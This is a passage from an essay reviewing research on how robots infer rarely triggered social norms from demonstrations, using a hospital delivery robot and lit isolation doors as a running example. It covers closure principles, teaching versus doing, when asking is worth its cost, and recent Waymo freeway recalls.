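People allow for natural causes when they interpret physical traces. In a review of research on such traces, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) note that people usually take order as a sign that someone has been there, but that this tendency can disappear or even reverse when a force such as gravity could have produced the order. A robot is likewise right not to infer care from dry shelves, but it would not be justified in inferring indifference either.

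The penalties for deviation and lost reachability do better here, because they protect a good condition whatever its cause. They would keep the archive dry and the distant vase intact, but they would also leave the train without a battery. A sensible combination would rely on the inferred weights where people had real opportunities to act otherwise, and penalize irreversible changes everywhere else. RLSP's simulations could help separate these cases, since they can estimate how often someone indifferent to a condition would have disturbed it.

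At the lit door, a reachability penalty would help only if the robot could predict that going in might spread an infection.

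## The case for extending norms from situations that were seen

A new porter who came to the lit door on the first morning could guess that the lamp meant "don't come in now" without working out how infections spread, because most people have seen a lamp over the door of an X-ray room or a recording studio. People who want robots to extend norms from familiar situations think most rare norms are likewise instances of something that comes up more often, so a learner with the right concepts has already seen evidence for them.

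### From places to concepts

Many constraint-inference methods attach norms to places on a map. Baert, Leroux and Simoens, in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, made such norms easier to read by training a neural network that engineers can translate into a logical rule. In their test, an agent had to cross a floor with a closed area, and the network's rule marked a position as forbidden if

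x < 10.9 and y > 7.6

The inferred area matched the true area well, and their overlap covered 86% of the two areas combined. Engineers can check such a rule quickly. But if the hospital opens a new ward upstairs, the rule won't cover it, because it refers only to coordinates on the old floor.

A rule over concepts, such as "keep clear of urgent care", applies upstairs as soon as the robot can recognize urgent care. It also draws on evidence from more situations. Suppose a porter meets staff wheeling a patient to surgery on about one trip in ten and waits for them to pass. The 200 recordings would then include about 20 such occasions. If the robot treats making way for emergency teams as a separate norm, that norm has only two triggers, and with q at 0.3 its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.18. If one norm covers both situations, it has 22 triggers, and its probability rises above 0.99.

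### Rules that carry over to new places

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns rules about the order of events, such as "avoid blue regions until you have reached a green one". It builds formulas from simple comparisons and operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It starts with a population of formulas, swaps parts between them, changes them at random, and favours short formulas that every demonstration satisfies but the learner's own trips often break. It then trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the best formula, adds that policy's trips to the comparison, and repeats the process four or five times.

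In the navigation tests, the learner saw 20 demonstrations and then had to apply its formula in a larger space, where the coloured regions differed in number, size and position. In another test, a simulated gripper learned to insert a peg into holes tilted by up to 10 degrees, then faced holes tilted by 45 and 90 degrees. Five other methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs in the new environments. The one exception was a method that often got stuck at the start of a wiping task. ILCL had the lowest violation rates but still broke the rule in 63.3% of runs on the peg task. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to counting every slight violation, and partly to a training method that trades some compliance for reward. Among runs that fully obeyed examples of the learned formulas, violation rates for the true rules ranged from 0% to 18.5%.

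The navigation formulas carry over because they refer to the distance to the nearest red, green or blue region rather than to coordinates. Cho and colleagues supplied those distances. The hospital's engineers could similarly supply the distance to the nearest lit lamp, but only if they already thought that lamps might matter.

Norms also have exceptions. In *Symplex*, Deane and Ray (2025) use inductive logic programming, which generalizes examples into logical rules, to learn the norms of a simulated road. Their system first learned to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on a red light. They then added demonstrations with a pothole in the road, and the system learned a rule against entering it. A car that could never leave the road would have been stuck, but Symplex assigns a penalty for breaking each rule, with larger penalties for newer rules. Leaving the road therefore carried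 a smaller penalty than entering the pothole, and the car drove around it. In *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Deane and Ray (2025) also weight rules by the order in which the system learns them, and report better efficiency and accuracy than existing methods when the rules have no exceptions.

Giving priority to the norm learned most recently would often suit rare norms, since a robot tends to learn them late. But when a norm is learned has little to do with its importance. If the robot learned the isolation norm in March and a rule about parking trolleys in April, the parking rule would take priority.

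In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little learn obligations as well as prohibitions from shoppers in a simulated supermarket. If every demonstrator who reaches a location does the same thing there, their learner treats that action as obligatory. If demonstrators differ, it treats all their actions as permitted, and it forbids everything else. From 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a basket, it found an obligatory action for 278 of 349 locations. With so few choices left, it fetched the basket almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable.

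Most of these "obligations" are just efficient steps towards the basket. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that their learner can't tell such steps from real obligations, and that rules about particular locations don't transfer well to another shop. A second algorithm therefore looks for locations that all the demonstrations pass through and records what changes between those locations. From two shopping trips with different lists, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay, and leave. These rules would make sense in any supermarket. But the method keeps only what every demonstration has in common, so if the engineers ran it on all 200 hospital recordings, it would leave out the emergency norm, which shaped only two of them.

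### Concepts that agree until the trigger

The main objection to extending norms is that many concepts fit the same recordings. "Keep clear of urgent care" explains why porters waited on those 22 occasions, but so does "give way to anything moving faster than the trolley". The two rules differ when a team is kneeling around a visitor who has collapsed in the lobby. Nobody there is moving fast, so a robot that learned the rule about speed would drive straight past the patient. Both rules predict the recordings equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. More recordings of the same kind would make the robot more confident that it should give way in corridors, but would not help it choose between the rules.

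The lamps have the same problem. Suppose the engineers add recordings from the X-ray department, where porters wait outside a room while its lamp is lit and go in a minute later. At least three rules fit:

| Rule learned from the X-ray rooms | What the robot does at the lit isolation door |
|---|---|
| Stay out while X-rays are in use | Goes in |
| Wait outside until the lamp goes out | Waits, possibly for days, with the medicine |
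| Don't go through a door with a lit lamp | Finds another route |

A learned formula can look almost identical to the true one but differ in a rare case. In one of Cho and colleagues' navigation tasks, the agent had to always avoid red regions, and to avoid blue regions until it reached a green one. The learned formula put both requirements inside the "until". This makes almost no difference for an agent that starts away from green, because "always avoid red" covers the whole run once it applies at the first step. But an agent that starts next to a green region satisfies the learned formula immediately and may then enter red regions, which people reading the formula could easily miss.

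Better recordings can sometimes distinguish between the concepts. A single recording of a porter steering well clear of a stationary team would be strong evidence against the rule about speed. But someone has to notice that the two rules differ in that situation before they can request the recording. Without it, the robot's choice depends on which concept it initially rated as more probable.

### Language models as a source of priors

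Language models are an obvious source of such prior beliefs, because people have written a great deal about hospitals, lamps and emergencies. Oldenburg and Tan suggested using them this way in 2024. A robot can also store the norm itself in ordinary language. In *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025), a constraint can be text that a language model applies to the robot's possible plans, and a language model rewrites the text as the robot gathers data about its user. This makes it easy to express a concept such as "urgent care" without defining it in terms of speeds and distances.

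In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models know ordinary norms. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, and had 555 Americans rate the appropriateness of a sample of them from 0 to 9. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation and were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings. Among later models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7% of participants, OpenAI's GPT-5 than 97.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

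The comparison favours the models somewhat, because they were estimating an average while the participants gave their own opinions. Still, this is impressive, and newer models may well do better. The trouble for rare norms is in the exceptions. These are some of GPT-4.5's largest errors:

| Scenario | GPT-4.5's estimate | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 3.02 | 7.72 |
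| Reading in church | 2.73 | 6.43 |
| Running at a football game | 7.77 | 4.55 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 7.85 | 5.39 |

None of these is dangerous, but a robot relying on the model would wrongly treat reading in church as rude. All 15 situations are everyday ones, such as being on a bus or in a park, so the study can't show how accurate the models are about emergencies.

Strimling and colleagues also found that different models tend to make the same errors, so a second model is a poor check on the first. Suppose two models each answer one in ten yes-or-no questions about norms incorrectly. If their errors were independent, their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 81, raising a probability of 0.5 to 0.99. If they always made the same errors, the first model's answer would raise the probability to 0.9 and the second's would leave it there.

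I therefore expect a language model to be right about the lit door, where the norm has an obvious purpose and many hospitals have similar norms.

 It is less reliable for a norm that exists in only one hospital, or one that reverses the usual rule.

### Other people's conduct and reactions

The robot can also get more evidence from the situations it has seen by watching other people as well as the porters. Oldenburg and Tan's learner assumes that everyone shares the same norms, whatever each person wants. It applies Bayes' rule to each action it observes, and works out how likely the action would be under a norm by planning what each person would do if that norm held. Suppose the two recorded emergencies also show 13 nurses, cleaners and visitors making way. If each person decides independently, the recordings contain 15 tests of the norm, enough to make the robot 95% sure of it when q is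 0.3. People in a corridor often copy each other, so the true figure is probably lower.

To keep the calculation manageable, the learner updates the probability of each norm as if it were the only one. Overlapping norms therefore all gain support from the same evidence. "Make way for emergency teams" and "make way for anyone running" would both become more probable, although either alone would explain what people did. Oldenburg and Tan found many such overlaps among the norms their learner accepted.

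They also tested whether norms survive when older agents die and new ones learn from those who remain. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied to only one role, so a new agent had at most one experienced agent to learn it from. Agents also often abandoned an obligation halfway through because they kept changing which norms to follow. A hospital whose new robots learn from its old ones could similarly lose its emergency norm.

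People's reactions to violations are another source of evidence. Suppose a porter goes through a lit door and a nurse objects. As before, followers of a norm break it 5% of the time and indifferent porters 30% of the time. If nurses object to 90% of violations, and to 2% of permitted entries for some unrelated reason, the likelihood ratio is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.02) = 7.5

The nurse's objection raises the probability of the norm from 0.1 to 0.45, about as much as seeing six porters comply would. The violation alone would have lowered it. But a norm that people never break produces no objections, and objections can be vague. If the nurse only glares, the robot has to work out whether the porter's mistake was the door, the noise or the missing badge.

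### What trivial rules reveal about important ones

Rules with little practical purpose come up often, and they can help in inferring rules that are rarely triggered. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if following it brings nobody else a direct material benefit, as with many dress codes. They argue that members of a group can learn from silly rules whether people enforce the group's rules at all.

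In their model, each interaction involves a possible victim, a bystander, and an outsider who might break a rule. The outsider complies only if the bystander is a punisher, someone who punishes violations. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a small amount in every interaction by signalling that they will punish. Members don't know what share of the group are punishers, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet, and they leave if staying no longer seems worthwhile. Ignoring the loss from signalling, staying is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers.

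Silly interactions happen in addition to the important ones. If nine interactions in ten are silly, a member sees 20 bystanders in the time it takes for two important interactions. Starting from a vague belief that 60% are punishers, seeing 12 punishers among those 20 reduces the belief's standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.10. Seeing one punisher in two important interactions would reduce it only to 0.22.

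Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each setting:

| Situation | Effect of having many silly rules |
|---|---|
| 60% are punishers, and members are already fairly sure of this | More groups shrink or collapse, because the signals cost something and teach little |
| 60% are punishers, but members have become unsure | If signals are cheap, more groups survive |
| Only 40% are punishers, and members are unsure | If signals are cheap, groups break up sooner, which is better for their members |

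When members had become unsure and signals placed little burden on them, about 75% of the groups in which 90% of interactions were silly still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to reinforcement learning agents.

The agents in the 2018 model know every rule from the start, so they learn about enforcement from silly rules, but not what a rare rule requires. Learning about enforcement from a common rule can still help the hospital robot, because it can make a single observation of a rare situation much more informative. Suppose the robot has seen nurses object to 45 of 50 badly parked trolleys, and then sees a porter go through a lit door in front of a nurse who doesn't object. If nurses are equally strict about doors, this divides the odds on the isolation norm by about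 59. In a hospital where nurses object to only one violation in five, the same event divides the odds by about 7.

The distinction also helps a robot that moves to another hospital. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, important rules probably vary only when there is a reason, while silly rules can vary for any reason or none. The robot should expect the new hospital to control infections too, but shouldn't assume it has the same rules about badges. When the robot can't follow every rule, it should give up the silly ones first.

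### Rules with no general reason behind them

A robot can't derive arbitrary rules from general ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe how the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, make arrows. The men smoke the feathers, use only dark ones, and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used only nine of them. A learner that understood only how arrows work would drop most of these practices, but the Awá treat them as rules and mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers. General norms can even suggest the wrong behavior. In an example from *SCENE* (2026), which tests language models in simulated group chats, a group of friends prefers jokes to open sympathy when one of them shares bad news.

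Learners have to pick up such rules from the people around them, and language models are still not very good at this. In NormGym, where the norms are arbitrary and hidden, the best model Li and colleagues tested finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of tests. Further training helped somewhat but hardly improved the models' ability to learn from other agents' behaviour.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found that models also copy too much. A newcomer model joined a group of AI agents that discussed exam questions but answered "No response" to anyone who broke a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol in every message. Some members also had habits that nobody enforced, and newcomers copied these along with the norm. The better they followed the norm, the more habits they copied. The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave members habits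 that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models mostly didn't become more selective. With the strongest model the researchers used for inferring norms, Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

Many rare norms combine a general reason with an arbitrary detail. The robot can infer from "keep clear of urgent care" that it should move its trolley out of the emergency team's way, but not which wall to use if the hospital's teams always run on the right and expect trolleys on the left. Suppose both porters in the recordings pulled over to the left. Without a convention, two porters choosing at random would pick the same wall half the time, so the recordings give a likelihood ratio of only 2 in favour of a convention.

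## Do demonstrators mean their silence as permission or prohibition?

If the two porters who pulled over to the left had known that a robot would learn from them, they could have deliberately shown which wall to use, and could have asked a nurse to switch on a lamp. What a learner should infer from the things they never showed depends partly on whether they were choosing what to show, and on what they expected the learner to infer from what they left out.

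### The rules of mice

A closure principle determines whether actions that a set of norms doesn't cover are allowed or forbidden. Natural liberty allows whatever the norms don't expressly forbid, while residual prohibition forbids whatever they don't expressly allow. These principles resemble the permissive and conservative defaults, but they start from stated rules rather than demonstrations.

People use both principles. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that people who learn prohibitions tend to infer natural liberty, while people who learn permissions tend to infer residual prohibition. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, replicated this with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, where an older mouse teaches the others the rules. The rule book has only two. For half of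 the participants, the rules allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and for the other half they forbade it. Another 40 adults read that mice must visit those two barns. Everyone then rated a visit to the green barn by a mouse called Marky, on three scales from 1 to 6:

| The two rules | Permissible | Forbidden | Obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
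| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

None of the rules mentioned the green barn, but its average permissibility rating was nearly four points higher after two prohibitions than after two permissions.

Nichols and Gaus also gave people one prohibition and one permission. People still tended to infer natural liberty, the principle that whatever is not forbidden is allowed, which fits Gaus and Nichols's social argument for it. But the tendency was weaker when the action might do harm, so these results better support reading silence as permission when an action seems harmless than when it might be harmful.

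Participants disagreed about the obligation rules. The average permissibility rating of 4.02 was not reliably above the middle of the scale, and the standard deviation was 2.27, close to the largest possible for that average. Many participants must therefore have chosen answers near either end. If everyone had chosen either 1 or 6, about 60% would have chosen 6. Stegall and colleagues read the results as natural liberty because participants did reliably reject the idea that the green barn was forbidden, though a sizeable minority apparently thought it was.

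They also told a simpler version of the story to 103 children aged four to six, out of a planned 120. Among children who heard two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said Marky could go into the green barn, and older children were more likely to say so. Among those who heard two permissions, 23 of 34 said Marky couldn't, a result just short of statistical significance. Children differed from adults on obligations, with 23 of 33 saying it was not okay to go into the green barn when mice had to go into the red and yellow ones.

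Young children may be stricter about norms, or may confuse what people have to do with what they can do. Stegall and colleagues also suggest that the adults' answers could reflect a culture that values personal choice, and that adults in societies with tighter norms might answer more like the children. A hospital has fairly tight norms, so its porters might expect a stricter reading of their silence than people answering an online survey about mice would.

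Neither age group inferred a new obligation from any of the rules. This is a problem for the emergency norm, because the robot could not infer it from either closure principle. Natural liberty would let the robot continue past the team, and residual prohibition, like the conservative default, would leave it with no permitted response. A person who wants the robot to make way has to tell it to, show it how, or rely on it to extend a duty it already knows.

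### What a helpful teacher leaves out

Nichols and Gaus predicted their main results from a theory of pedagogical sampling, in which learners assume that a teacher knows the rules and chooses the most informative examples. Suppose the hospital has 400 doors and porters may not use six of them. A helpful head porter would list those six, and a newcomer could assume that the other 394 are allowed, because the head porter would have listed any others that were forbidden. If porters could use only six doors, the head porter would list those instead, and the newcomer could assume that any unlisted door is forbidden.

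The inference is strong if the teacher is reliable. Suppose the head porter remembers each door that belongs on the list 90% of the time. If a door is missing from a list of prohibitions, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.1, or 10, in favour of the door being allowed. The same ratio favours the door being forbidden if the list is of permissions. A newcomer who starts from even odds becomes 91% sure in either case.

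A preference for short lists can't explain the barn results, though, because with four barns and two rules, a list of the permitted barns would be as long as a list of the forbidden ones. Participants more likely relied on the statement that the book had only two rules. A book containing only two permissions would be pointless if mice could visit every barn anyway.

The recordings of the porters have no such statement, and nobody selected their contents to teach anything. Still, by analogy with the barns, an ordinary trip down a corridor looks like permission to use it, and the detour around the quiet ward looks like a prohibition on the ward. The recordings would then mix both kinds of rule, and people tend to infer natural liberty from such a mixture. But this inference rests on studies of stated rules and may well fail for demonstrations, because a porter who walks down a corridor to deliver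 medicine isn't telling anyone that they may walk there.

Whether a recording was made to teach matters a lot at the lit door. Suppose the head porter makes a training video and can have the lamps switched on for it. The video has a 90% chance of showing a lit lamp if there is a norm about lit lamps, and a 20% chance if there isn't. A video without a lit lamp then divides the odds on the norm by 8, which lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.53. The 200 ordinary recordings leave the probability at 0.9, because the porters had no control over the lamps. A robot that mistook those recordings for lessons would wrongly lose most of its caution.

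A different video could have the opposite effect. In one titled "Places you may take a trolley", the head porter might include a lit door half the time if porters were allowed to use it and never if they weren't. Leaving out lit doors would then double the odds that a norm exists, raising its probability from 0.9 to 0.95. The robot therefore needs to know both that someone was teaching and what they were trying to convey.

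### Showing and doing

People do behave differently when they are teaching. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this by starting with an onlooker who assumes that the demonstrator is only doing a task. A demonstrator who wants to show the task chooses actions that would lead this onlooker to the right conclusion:

P(j | R, showing) = P(R | j)^α / Σ P(R | j′)^α, over all possible trips j′

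Here R is the true reward, including any penalties for going where one shouldn't, and P(R | j) is the probability the onlooker assigns to R after seeing trip j. The constant α measures how strongly the demonstrator favours informative trips.

In the hospital, suppose a porter can take either the usual corridor or a side passage that is two minutes slower. The learner initially thinks it equally likely that norms allow or forbid the passage. If β is 1, as in the earlier examples, a porter who may use the passage and is only doing the job takes it on 12% of trips. A porter who is trying to show that it is allowed takes it on 68% of trips, with α at 1. Seeing the usual corridor three times therefore has very different effects on the learner's belief that the passage is allowed:

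| | Porter is doing the job | Porter is showing, and the learner knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trip | 50% | 50% |
| After one trip by the usual corridor | 47% | 24% |
| After three such trips | 41% | 3% |

Avoiding a place therefore suggests a prohibition much more strongly when the demonstrator is teaching. A porter can use the passage to show that it is allowed, but staying out is the only way to show that it is forbidden. The training video about lamps instead suggested that there was no prohibition, because the head porter could have shown one clearly by walking up to a lit door and turning back.

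Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments. In one, participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other half earned a bonus based on how well a partner who watched them would do. The second group more often chose a path that ruled out the other goals early, even though reaching the goal was enough to reveal it. For two of the goals, they did so on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

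The other experiment is closer to learning norms. A grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. The participants knew which colours were safe. Those doing the task went straight to the goal, while those showing it wandered across several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. Participants who were showing the task returned to earlier squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those doing it. A standard reward-learning algorithm that had no model of teaching also learned the true rewards better from the participants who were showing the task.

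Extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty in this game, and the two groups earned about the same. Porters on a busy shift would lose time by taking extra steps, so recordings of ordinary work should contain little deliberate showing, even if the porters know about the camera.

In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) later gave the tile demonstrations to new observers and asked them to judge which colours were safe. Demonstrations from people who were showing raised the odds of a correct judgment by about 50%, while telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised them by only about 14%. In another experiment, some tiles let a player jump over dangerous ones, and observers judged whether these tiles were strong or weak. Showing more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate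 made no detectable difference. Ho and colleagues point out that this experiment had only two possible answers, which left less room for interpretation to help.

Most of the benefit in these experiments came from what demonstrators did, and little came from observers knowing why they did it, which is encouraging for algorithms that don't model teaching. But the observers judged colours or tiles they had seen or could have seen in use, so the experiments don't show what people infer about something that never came up, such as a fourth colour that was not on the grid.

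Knowing that an action is meant to communicate can matter more to children than knowing that it is deliberate. Ho and colleagues discuss a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult was tidying up and a wooden block landed on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds later explored similar blocks more if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had put the block there on purpose without addressing them. The silent, deliberate placement had no more effect than an apparent accident. This suggests that the porters' actions in the recordings aren't lessons just because they are deliberate.

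A robot may be able to tell whether a demonstrator is showing it something or just working. Ho and colleagues modeled an observer who is unsure whether the demonstrator means to inform anyone. The model rated demonstrations as more deliberately informative when they came from people who were showing. The hospital robot could similarly look for loops, pauses and pointless visits. If it found none, it should treat the trips as ordinary work and infer nothing extra from what they leave out.

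Even a willing teacher may need words to convey what demonstrations leave out. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compares teaching by demonstration with teaching by explanation and concludes that demonstrations are robust but imprecise, since the learner has to work out the reason for each action. It suggests starting with demonstrations and then adding specific corrections in words. For example, a porter could show the route to the laboratory and then mention the lamps.

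### When no law covers the case

Courts have to decide cases even when no rule seems to cover them. Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, argues that American law has closure rules for such cases. Under the rule of lenity, a court resolves unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Where no such rule applies, the burden of persuasion normally falls on whoever asks the court to act. They have to show that the law supports their request, so they lose if the law contains no answer.

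Critics reply that closure rules can have gaps too, since it may be unclear who bears the burden. Capps answers that the same default settles this. Suppose a plaintiff can't establish either that the defendant broke a rule or that the defendant bears the burden of persuasion. Because the plaintiff asked the court to act, the plaintiff loses on the burden and then on the original claim. The default would settle any further unclear rules about burdens in the same way.

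Legal philosophers disagree about whether every legal system contains a closure rule. In 1979 Joseph Raz argued that whatever the law doesn't prohibit is by definition permitted, so the law's silence can't leave a gap. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, objects that if "permitted" means only "not prohibited", this principle is a tautology and a judge can't use it to decide a case. A judge's duty to dismiss a claim that no law covers has to come from a social source, such as legislation.

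Criminal law usually permits whatever it doesn't prohibit, under the principle that there is no crime without a law. Civil law often doesn't, because deciding that one party was free to act also denies the other party's claim, and courts have no general reason to refuse compensation for every harmful act that nobody had specifically forbidden in advance. Argentina's constitution expressly permits whatever the law doesn't prohibit, which would be redundant if Raz were right that legal silence already implies permission.

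Capps's argument is compatible with Navarro's view that people have to adopt a closure rule before anyone can rely on it, because the argument is only about the American system and relies on rules that American courts apply.

Navarro also points out that Raz treats "the law does not establish a conclusive reason to stay out" as equivalent to "the law establishes that there is no conclusive reason to stay out". The robot should avoid the same step, because the porters' recordings establish neither a norm about lit lamps nor the absence of one. Lit doors are also more like civil law than criminal law, because a robot's freedom to go in may leave the next patient it visits worse off.

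The hospital could adopt a closure rule, which sets whether the robot treats whatever the demonstrations leave out as allowed or forbidden, and tell its porters before they record anything. The porters would then have a reason to include a lit lamp if omissions count as allowed, or every useful route if omissions count as forbidden. Either rule would make their silence more informative, but only about situations they think of, as with answers to direct questions.

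### Replacing the rules with demonstrations

A version of the barn study could test whether closure principles carry over to demonstrations. Participants would watch films of an older mouse instead of reading rules, and would rate the green barn both before and after. The films would differ in three ways:

- The mouse either visits the red and yellow barns or takes long detours around them.
- Participants learn either that the mouse made the film to teach newcomers or that a camera recorded an ordinary week.
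- The green barn is either open all week, so that the mouse could have gone in, or locked.

These variations make eight groups. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, about 63 people per group, or roughly 500 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between any two groups.

If an ordinary act works like a permission and a detour like a prohibition, ratings of permissibility should fall towards 1.93 after visits and rise towards 5.74 after detours, even in films of an ordinary week. If closure depends on a teacher's choices, the ratings should change mainly in the teaching films. The locked barn is the closest match to the isolation signs, since the mouse could not show anything about it. A careful observer of an ordinary week should rate the barn the same before and after the film.

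The people who make the films matter as much as those who watch them. Researchers could ask participants to demonstrate the rules for a partner, as in the tile experiment, and then ask what the partner should conclude about a barn that never appeared. A conservative default would match what demonstrators meant if most answered "stay out", and a permissive one would if most answered "go in". Many might answer that they hadn't thought about it, in which case their silence meant neither permission nor prohibition.

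## Which mistake costs more, and when a question is worth its price

If the porters meant nothing by never showing a lit lamp, the robot has to weigh the harm of entering when it shouldn't against the delay of an unnecessary detour and the time it takes to find a nurse to ask.

### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a norm forbids an act, B the benefit of the act, V the harm of a violation (larger than B), and c the cost of asking. The robot gets p from its prior and the likelihood ratio. If answers are always right, its options are worth:

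| Choice | If the norm forbids the act | If it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | B − V | B | B − pV |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | −c | B − c | (1 − p)B − c |

Acting is better than refraining if p is below B/V. Asking is better than acting if c is less than p(V − B), the loss the robot can expect from wrongly going ahead. Asking is better than refraining if c is less than (1 − p)B, the benefit it can expect to miss by needlessly holding back. Asking is therefore the best choice when

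c/(V − B) < p < 1 − c/B

The robot should act below this range and refrain above it. If c is more than B(V − B)/V, the range is empty and a question is never worth asking.

Suppose B is 1, for the two minutes the robot saves, and c is 0.5, for the minute it takes to find a nurse. With p at 0.1, compare the lit door, where a violation is as bad as 200 minutes of delay, with a shortcut through the hospital kitchen, where it's as bad as ten:

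| | Lit door (V = 100) | Kitchen (V = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −9 | 0.5 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Asking is best if p is between | 0.5% and 50% | 12.5% and 50% |

The robot should ask about the door but go through the kitchen without asking. If there is nobody to ask, it should avoid the door unless p is below 1%, and use the kitchen unless p is above 20%. So with the same p, the conservative default is right for the door and the permissive default is right for the kitchen.

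If an engineer puts p at 0.9 for the lit door, as in the earlier example of a strong prior, the robot should take the detour without asking. On a single trip, asking would cost 0.5 and gain only 0.1 on average.

This rule accounts for how bad a violation would be, unlike the drone planner that divided travel time by the probability of safety. But somebody has to supply that figure, V, because recordings without a lit lamp contain no more evidence about it than about p.

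### Irreversible mistakes

A robot often faces the same choice again and can learn from what happened the first time. Suppose the kitchen shortcut comes up on 100 trips, and a cook objects as soon as the robot breaks a norm against it. A robot that tries the shortcut and gives it up after an objection can expect a total of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 4, or 89.6. A robot that asks first can expect 89.5, so trying is slightly better. But if no cook ever objects, the first robot keeps taking the shortcut even if a norm forbids it, and its expected total falls to 50. Asking first is therefore worthwhile if nobody would point out the mistake, even when a violation does fairly little harm.

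At the lit door, entering to see whether anyone objects is a bad way to learn, because an objection can't undo a patient's infection. The risk also grows with repetition. If each wrongful entry has a 1% chance of starting a fatal infection, 100 such entries have a 63% chance of starting at least one. Refraining usually leaves the choice open, since a robot that takes the detour today can still use the door tomorrow.

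If engineers set V extremely high for anything irreversible, they would bring back approval fatigue. At a V of one million, the robot should ask whenever p is above one in two million, so it would ask about almost everything.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Driverless cars face these choices on public roads. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame on November 5, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year.

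Both norms apply in rare situations that are easy to mistake for ordinary ones. Patrol cars that hold back traffic have distinctive markings, but they move much like other slow cars, which a driver may normally overtake.

What Waymo has published doesn't support treating these incidents as failures of learning from demonstrations, because it describes several methods and doesn't attribute a particular norm to a particular kind of training. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company used to rely heavily on recordings of human driving, and that its cars' own driving now far exceeds those recordings. Waymo also trains the software with rewards and penalties in simulation. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also describes a separate layer of software that checks every planned path against traffic laws, and a model trained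 with Google's Gemini that helps to interpret such things as a police officer's hand signals.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, covers 13 entries into freeway construction zones that spring. Six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and seven drove between the cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day. Waymo says the software failed to recognize the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In terms of the decision rule, a car that doesn't recognize a closure puts p near zero, while a car with the wrong priorities sets V too low compared with other harms.

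Waymo changed the software to correct both problems and to slow the cars in suspected construction zones. It began returning to freeways on June 25. Yet Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways.

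This applies the conservative default to a whole class of road, which makes sense because a car that doesn't recognize a closure won't ask about it. The incidents also show that V can include more than collisions and injuries. Waymo reported neither, but the incidents still led to the loss of every driverless freeway ride in the country.

The second recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a Waymo that followed an officer's directions, briefly lost sight of the officer when something blocked its view, and was then in a collision. An officer's instruction still applies when the officer is hidden from view, so losing sight of the officer is very weak evidence that the norm has lapsed. Waymo finished the software update for this recall on November 6.

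### When the answer is wrong

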